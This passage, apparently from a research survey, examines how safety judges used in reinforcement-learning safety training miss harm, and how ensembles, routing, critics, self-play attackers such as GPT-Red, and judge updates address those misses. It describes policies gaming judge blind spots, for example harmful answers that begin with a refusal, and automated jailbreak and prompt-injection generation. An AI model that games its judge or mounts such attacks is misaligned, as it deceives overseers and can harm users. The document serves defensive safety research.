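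Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained base with ensembles whose members did not. Each type of ensemble, and a single reward model, picked the best of several summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time for ensembles with separate bases, 87.3% for ensembles with a shared base and 85.3% for the single reward model.

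Reward models in the ensemble that shared a pretrained base tended to overrate the same answers. Pretraining the bases separately reduced these shared errors but did not eliminate them. The assistant policy came to use lists in about half its answers, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. Their errors still had common sources because the five bases were trained on different samples of the same collection of text, and the reward models on the same human comparisons.

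Eisenstein and colleagues also found a problem with taking the lowest score. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt without changing how it ranks the answers. The constants cancel when GRPO averages the scores and compares answers within a group, but they can determine which model's score is lowest. The researchers therefore trained their reward models to keep scores centered near zero. Even so, taking the lowest score generally worked worse than the other methods.

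An ensemble needs less compute if its members share a base. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers and got results similar to those of three complete models. But the three outputs depend on the same internal representation, so they would probably all miss harm that the representation does not capture.

Later theory explains both the gains and the limit. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that as more reward models are averaged, the best policy approaches the one that would be best under their expected score. The models' errors therefore cancel if the expected score is correct, but if every model tends to overrate a kind of harmful answer, adding more of them only makes that bias more consistent.

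### Several judges in safety training

Recent safety training often uses more than one judge, but the judges usually measure different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on a method with one model for helpfulness and another for harm. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which trains models that read images as well as text, uses separate outputs of one reward model. The Qwen team's combined reward pairs a guard classifier with a helpfulness model. These designs can reduce over-refusal, but they have no second harm judge to catch what the first one misses.

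*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses specialist judges, but each is the policy itself, given a separate prompt for one of ten kinds of harm. An answer judged unsafe gets a reward of −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe and friendly one 2.5, so a friendly harmful answer that passes all ten checks could get twice the reward of a curt refusal.

Several judges can also help with testing. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained policies without its five test judges, then used those judges to compare the policies on five benchmarks. A policy rewarded by its own verification ranked first or second in all 25 comparisons, while one rewarded by an external judge fell outside the top two in nine. This makes it less likely that the first policy had only learned one judge's preferences, but all five judges could still miss the same harm.

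None of this shows whether adding harm judges would make a policy safer where the first judge fails to recognize harm. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical policies with one harm judge or several and having people label the answers.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

With confidence routing, a stronger judge sees only the answers on which the first judge is unsure. If the first judge confidently passes a share $c$ of the harmful answers and is unsure about a share $u$, and the stronger judge misses a share $s$ of those uncertain cases, the total missed is

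$$c + us$$

Even a perfect second judge cannot bring this below $c$. With Jev's figures, at least 11.2% of the harmful answers would still get through. This may be one reason delegating uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini did not reduce missed harm in Lee and colleagues' Llama runs.

Developers could also send the second judge a random sample of the confident passes. A 10% sample would catch at most about 10% of the confident misses, but it would help show how common those misses are and what kinds of answer they involve.

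Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a different measure of uncertainty. Their first judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compares two answers and estimates how far the pair is from its training examples. Unfamiliar pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, even if the first judge strongly prefers one answer. This could catch confident errors on an unfamiliar language or format. It would not help with errors learned from the training data, such as treating refusal wording as proof of safety, because those answers would look familiar.

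The table shows accuracy on two tests when DeepSeek-R1 judged 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs.

| Test | First judge only | Most uncertain pairs routed | Random pairs routed | DeepSeek-R1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all subjects | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| RM-Bench, all subjects | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
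| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Routing by uncertainty clearly beat random routing overall, but on safety it did worse on one test and better on the other. The stronger judge was at most two points better on safety, so there was little to gain from calling it.

Xu and colleagues also used routing during reinforcement learning, with four answers per prompt and a method close to GRPO. Sending 18.3% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, from 28.1% to 29.8%. With random routing, the win rate was 28.5%. They did not measure whether the trained policies gave harmful answers.

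Sending only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge reduces time by less than it reduces calls, because those cases are harder. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 took 55% as long as sending all of them.

### Giving one judge a critic

A weak judge may miss a problem that it could confirm if another model pointed it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

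The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the judge's rate of approving incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones stayed about the same. Approving an incorrect solution corresponds to missing harm. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument.

The combinations of critic and judge succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism. They failed when either condition was missing. In one failed combination, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

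Judging these tasks is only partly like judging harm. A critic can give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through it. A critic of a harmful answer could similarly translate a passage, decode it, or point out that a story contains working instructions. But whether an answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm often depends on context and on where a content policy draws the line, and no test settles that. A critic might also persuade the judge that harmless answers are dangerous. Elasky and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting verdicts, and they left tasks without exact answers to future work.

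*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares a safety judge made of several interacting models with simpler judges built on the same base models. It uses the judges to evaluate answers, not to train a policy.

### Choosing judges that err differently

Changing only the random seed or the prompt seems to do little to make judges' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding a second judge that differed only in its training seed was equivalent to adding just 0.11 of an independent judge. On one test, the errors of judges with the same style of prompt were no more alike than those of judges with different styles.

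The evidence for using different base models is better but mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar advantage for different families on one dataset but a small disadvantage on another. Leading models from different companies made errors about as similar as those of models from the same company.

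Combining leading models with small ones helped more. On RewardBench, the two groups' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07. But small models make more errors, so they could add many false alarms under the strict rule.

Combined judges can also take different inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a text classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activations. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the combination worked better, even though all the detectors were trained on similar data. These detectors filter a deployed model's output. If a probe that reads the policy's own activations were used as a reward, it might become less reliable as training changes those activations.

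Training each judge on different human labels or kinds of harm should help if the judges' shared error comes from their training data, as with refusals that were all labeled safe. However, none of these studies isolates that effect.

In the earlier results, PolyGuard caught 65% of an unsafe Ukrainian set and DuoGuard caught less than 1%, so adding PolyGuard to DuoGuard would catch at least another 64% of the set. The HarmBench classifier missed 36% of harmful answers written as stories, but Llama Guard 3 missed only 2%, so under the strict rule the pair could miss at most 2%. When a judge has a known blind spot, the second judge's miss rate there therefore matters more than its average correlation with the first.

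## Generating attacks and updating the judge during training

Harms that every judge on a fixed panel misses go unrecognized for the whole run, and the policy stops learning from a fixed set of prompts once it handles them all. Developers can update both the judges and the prompts during training. Another model can generate new attacks to widen the range of prompts, but the judges will still miss the same harms unless they are improved too.

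In self-play training, an attacker model rewrites a harmful request, the policy answers it, and a judge scores the exchange. The attacker earns reward when the judge labels the answer harmful, and the policy earns reward when the judge labels it safe. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the policy. Once the policy resists one kind of attack, that attack stops earning reward, so the attacker has to find another.

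### Self-play with a fixed judge

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless requests to look dangerous, the latter to discourage the defender from refusing everything. The guard classifier WildGuard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns reward for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. The attacker also earns a bonus if WildGuard gives the rewritten request the same label as the original.

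On WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests, this training cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training on fixed prompts with the same judge cut it only to 50.5%. Training the attacker against a policy that kept changing also kept the attacks varied. When the policy was frozen, 86.3% of attacks used a single tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Attacks spread over several exchanges, which were not part of the training, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

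Liu and colleagues argue that the policy did not just learn to satisfy WildGuard. Replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard during training gave slightly better results on most tests, and fewer attacks also succeeded when other automated judges scored the answers. These results make overfitting to one judge less likely, but they cannot rule out that the judges miss the same harmful answers. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, for example, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both passed many answers that began with a refusal and then gave the requested content.

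*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used separate models for the attacker and the policy and trained them alternately. The attacker saw no example attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting the policy to give a specific and convincing answer instead of refusing, and one for how fully that answer met the original request. Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker gains nothing by asking for something harmless.

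The researchers collected the successful attacks and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse them. GRPO raised the refusal rate on these attacks from 0% to just 48%, because most groups contained only harmful answers and gave almost no signal. They therefore sampled more answers from the partly trained policy, kept its best refusals, and used them for supervised training.

The average harmfulness score under five other attack methods fell by 43.2% after one round and by 76.0% after three. When attacks from one existing method replaced the attacker's prompts, the score fell by only 28.6% after one round, so the variety of the prompts mattered. But the score for translated requests from one test set rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

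Some of the improvement was probably over-refusal. The policy refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it answered only 44.4% of the XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for the same starting model. Automated judges scored all the safety results. People checked only the judge that rated whether answers met the original request. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84 on 100 answers.

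### GPT-Red, prompt injection and harmful requests

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker called GPT-Red with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. GPT-Red can test a draft attack on the policy, read the result and revise the attack before submitting it. They trained it against many policies because attackers trained against only one tended to produce a narrow class of attack.

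Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which someone without the necessary authority uses text to try to override the model's instructions. The text may come from the user or from something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In many of these tasks, as in *IH-Challenge*, a program can check whether the attack worked, so nobody has to decide what counts as harm.

Harmful requests need a less exact judge. Wallace and colleagues use rubrics that measure how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. They also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the policy to transform it, as well as attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

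OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and up to 89% in one. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked in scenarios from a public competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

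All these results concern prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on harmful requests, so its success is weak evidence about refusals.

The attackers also learned to exploit errors in the checking programs by finding ambiguous cases in which a program counted a reasonable answer as a violation. Self-play tends to uncover these false alarms because the attacker gets the same reward for a false alarm as for real harm, and no reward for harm the program misses.

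### Why the attacker avoids the judge's blind spot

The reward in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, makes this easy to see. A language model scores each answer from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for a complete safety failure. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{policy}} = 1 - r_{\text{attacker}}$$

If the policy gives a harmful answer and the judge scores it 1, the attacker earns 0 and the policy earns 1. The system also saves low-reward cases to practice again, and it would save this one as a failed attack. The attacker would then try another approach to the same goal, and the policy would not practice on the prompt that had just produced a harmful answer.

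Self-RedTeam's reward is safer in one respect because the judge also labels the request. The table shows what the policy earns if each part of the reward is worth 1 point and the judge recognizes every refusal.

| Judge's label for a harmful request | Judge's label for the harmful answer | Reward for the harmful answer | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe | 0 | +2 |
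| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe | +2 | 0 |

If the judge recognizes the request as harmful, refusing gets a higher reward even when the judge misses the harm in the answer. If the judge misses the harm in both the request and the answer, training pushes the policy towards harm. The attacker gets its lowest reward in that case, because it loses what the policy gains and also misses the bonus for preserving the request's label, so it learns to avoid the prompts on which the judge is most misleading.

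Self-RedTeam also has the policy answer each prompt once and compares that answer with the rest of the batch, whereas GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt. An undetected harmful answer with full reward is usually above the batch average, so training reinforces it even if the judge would miss every harmful answer to that prompt. Under GRPO, a group of equally rewarded answers would have no effect.

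Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the policy's answer to every prompt is safe "as judged by a reward model". If the judge scored the answer to some prompt as unsafe, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the policy would then do better by refusing everything. That contradicts the equilibrium. The proof uses only the judge's scores, so the result also holds for a policy that gives harmful answers wherever the judge fails to recognize the harm.

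Self-play could still make a policy safer in the judge's blind spot if refusal carries over from attacks the judge recognizes. To make an attacker search that blind spot directly, developers could reward it for eliciting answers that a reference judge flags but the training judge passes. The self-play systems described here do not do this, and the reference judge would have blind spots of its own.

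### Updating the judge with the policy's new answers

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. A safety judge can be updated in much the same way. Developers collect answers from the current policy, get them labeled, retrain the judge, and test it on labeled answers held out of the retraining. The answers have to be recent because a policy that has adapted to its judge writes differently from the models whose answers trained that judge.

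Which of the judge's errors people can correct depends on which answers they label. Suppose the policy gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful. The judge flags 150 of the harmful answers and 100 harmless ones, and passes the other 9,750. Labeling every flagged answer would correct the false alarms but find none of the 50 harmful answers the judge missed. Labeling a random 1,000 of the passed answers would find about five of them. If 9,000 of the passed answers are plain refusals that reviewers can set aside, labeling the remaining 750 would find all 50, except any that reviewers mistook for refusals.

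A reference judge can narrow the search further, but only for harm it recognizes. If developers retrain the old judge on its own labels, it mostly learns to repeat its mistakes.

### TriPlay-RL and the source of its labels

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker, the policy and the judge in turn, starting all three from the same Qwen3 model. The judge scores an answer −1 if it is harmful, 0 if it is a plain refusal and 1 if it is safe and useful.

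Other models label the judge's training data. Several safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and further models decide whether it is useful. The judge can therefore learn to recognize harm it used to miss, but only if most of the safety models recognize it. Models in such panels often make the same errors, as the studies of combined judges showed.

After training, the 14-billion-parameter judge labeled 98.2% of a test set correctly, up from 97.0%. The 8-billion version improved from 54.9% to 64.3%, and the 4-billion version from 48.2% to 56.2%. But Tan and colleagues kept only test answers that two automated labeling methods agreed on, which experts then checked. This filtering probably removed many ambiguous answers and any harmful ones the methods disagreed on, so the figures may overstate how well the judges handle difficult cases.

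The attack success rate against the largest policy fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The experiments do not show how much of these drops came from updating the judge, because no comparison run froze only the judge.

The three-level reward also makes the judge's misses more damaging. A harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a useful one earns 1, while a refusal earns 0. In a group of six refusals, one harmful answer that the judge catches and one that it misses, GRPO gives the missed answer an advantage of +2, the refusals 0 and the caught answer −2. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds may amplify the judge's errors.

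### Searching for a reward model's errors

REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looks for failures of the reward model rather than failures of the policy, which self-play attackers look for. To find bad answers that score too high, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, REFORM considers that policy's most likely next tokens and favors those that raise the reward model's score, while keeping the text fluent. If the finished answer scores above the good answer in the original pair, the search has found an error. A similar search with an ordinary policy finds good answers that score too low.

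REFORM adds these errors to the training data and retrains the reward model. It searches for errors near only 5% of the training pairs, the ones the model ranks most confidently. On two safety datasets, this made reward models 35% to 45% more robust on average to changes such as misspelled or repeated harmful words. Their accuracy on unaltered pairs did not fall.

The labels are the weak point because the method assumes that any answer from the reversed policy is bad. If that policy writes a harmless answer, retraining teaches the reward model to penalize it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check the quality of the generated answers, and they suggest adding human labels.

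REFORM was also less useful for finding missed harm than for finding false alarms. Its clearest advantage was in finding good answers that scored too low. Simpler methods, including random changes to the text, already found bad answers that scored too high, and the 2025 version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* notes a drop in coverage for such answers. Developers looking for missed harm could therefore start with the simpler methods.

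### Clearer rules and synthetic data

Sometimes a judge misses harm because its instructions do not mention that harm. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, trained a 12-billion-parameter judge to apply whatever rubric it receives, so that developers can change its rules without retraining it. They had GPT-4.1 write separate rubrics for many human-labeled answers. They then had each of these answers judged with its rubric, and discarded the rubric if the result did not match the human label.

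Lim and colleagues tested their judge on 520 human-labeled exchanges about finance, using three differently worded rubrics. It missed at most 7.2% of the unsafe answers under any rubric, while Llama Guard 3 missed between 5% and 27%. Many of the general models' errors were on harmful answers with a warning or an educational framing, which Lim and colleagues' judge flagged. However, they did not test answers written to deceive the judge. A new rubric also cannot help a judge that cannot interpret an answer's language or format.

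*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale Labs, found that stronger judges did not prevent exploitation when the rubric left out important kinds of failure. Judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric but the starting model when they did not.

Developers often generate training data for unfamiliar languages. DuoGuard, for example, was produced by training an attack generator and a classifier against each other on synthetic text, but it still missed nearly all of the unsafe Ukrainian set described earlier. CREST learned from machine translations and worked well in new languages, although its tests were also translations. Synthetic data can greatly extend a judge's coverage, but developers need to test the judge on text by native speakers to find out whether it has.

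New formats may be easier to cover. Eiras and colleagues tested judges with a rewriting method that left the human labels almost unchanged, so developers could also use it to produce training examples, though only in formats they had thought of.

### Repairs that move the problem or make it worse

Correcting one bias in a judge can lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and penalized long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also stated its answers with more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither of these side effects appeared in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused both.

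The earlier calculation for a judge that catches only some of the harm suggests a similar effect for refusals, which this experiment did not test. If developers fix a judge to recognize harmful stories but not harmful code, harmful code can become more common as harmful stories become rarer. Total harm still falls in that calculation, so the fix is worth making, but a test of stories alone would greatly overstate its benefit.

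Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Whether a repair succeeds depends on what the policy writes after training with the repaired reward. They therefore recommend training or selecting answers with both the original and the repaired reward and comparing the results, including features that the repair did not target. This comparison can detect only the side effects that researchers measure. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out that the repair had shifted the problem.

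A new version of a judge can also miss about as much harm as the old one, as Jev's did. Retraining can also make a judge worse. When Lim and colleagues mixed the generated rubrics into training from the start, the average miss rate rose from about 10% to 13%. Introducing the rubrics gradually lowered it to about 6%.

### A schedule of checks

No study has tested a complete schedule for checking and updating a safety judge, but the evidence suggests when to check and where human labels are most useful.

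| When | What to check | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Which harmful answers the judge passes among the starting policy's answers, including answers to generated attacks, and whether it ranks them below refusals | People |
| Every 50 to 100 steps | New answers that the training judge passes and that are not plain refusals, some chosen at random and some because a reference judge flagged them | People, after the reference judge |
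| Before replacing the judge | The new version's verdicts on old misses, recent answers and harmless requests | People, using answers kept out of the judge's training |
| Before continuing with the new judge | Short runs with the old and new judges from the same policy, compared on every known kind of harm and on over-refusal | People who do not know which judge trained which policy |
| After training | Answers to attacks from people and from an attacker that took no part in training | People |

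The reference judge should stay the same throughout the run. If developers update it along with the training judge, measured harm could fall because the standard changed rather than the policy. Regular checks are necessary because a policy can change greatly within 100 steps, as it did in one of the runs by Lee and colleagues.

Small samples can rule out common misses but not rare ones. If people label 300 randomly chosen answers and find no harm that the judge missed, the judge could still be missing harm in about 1% of such answers. Six checks of that size would cover 1,800 answers, or 2.3% of those in a run like that of Lee and colleagues. At least two people should label each answer using a written definition of harm, since the two annotators in that study often disagreed.

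Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, observes that researchers rarely check the judge behind a published attack success rate, and tests two common kinds of judge on 596 human-labeled answers. A public set like this can help compare judges before training, but it cannot replace labels on the policy's own recent answers.
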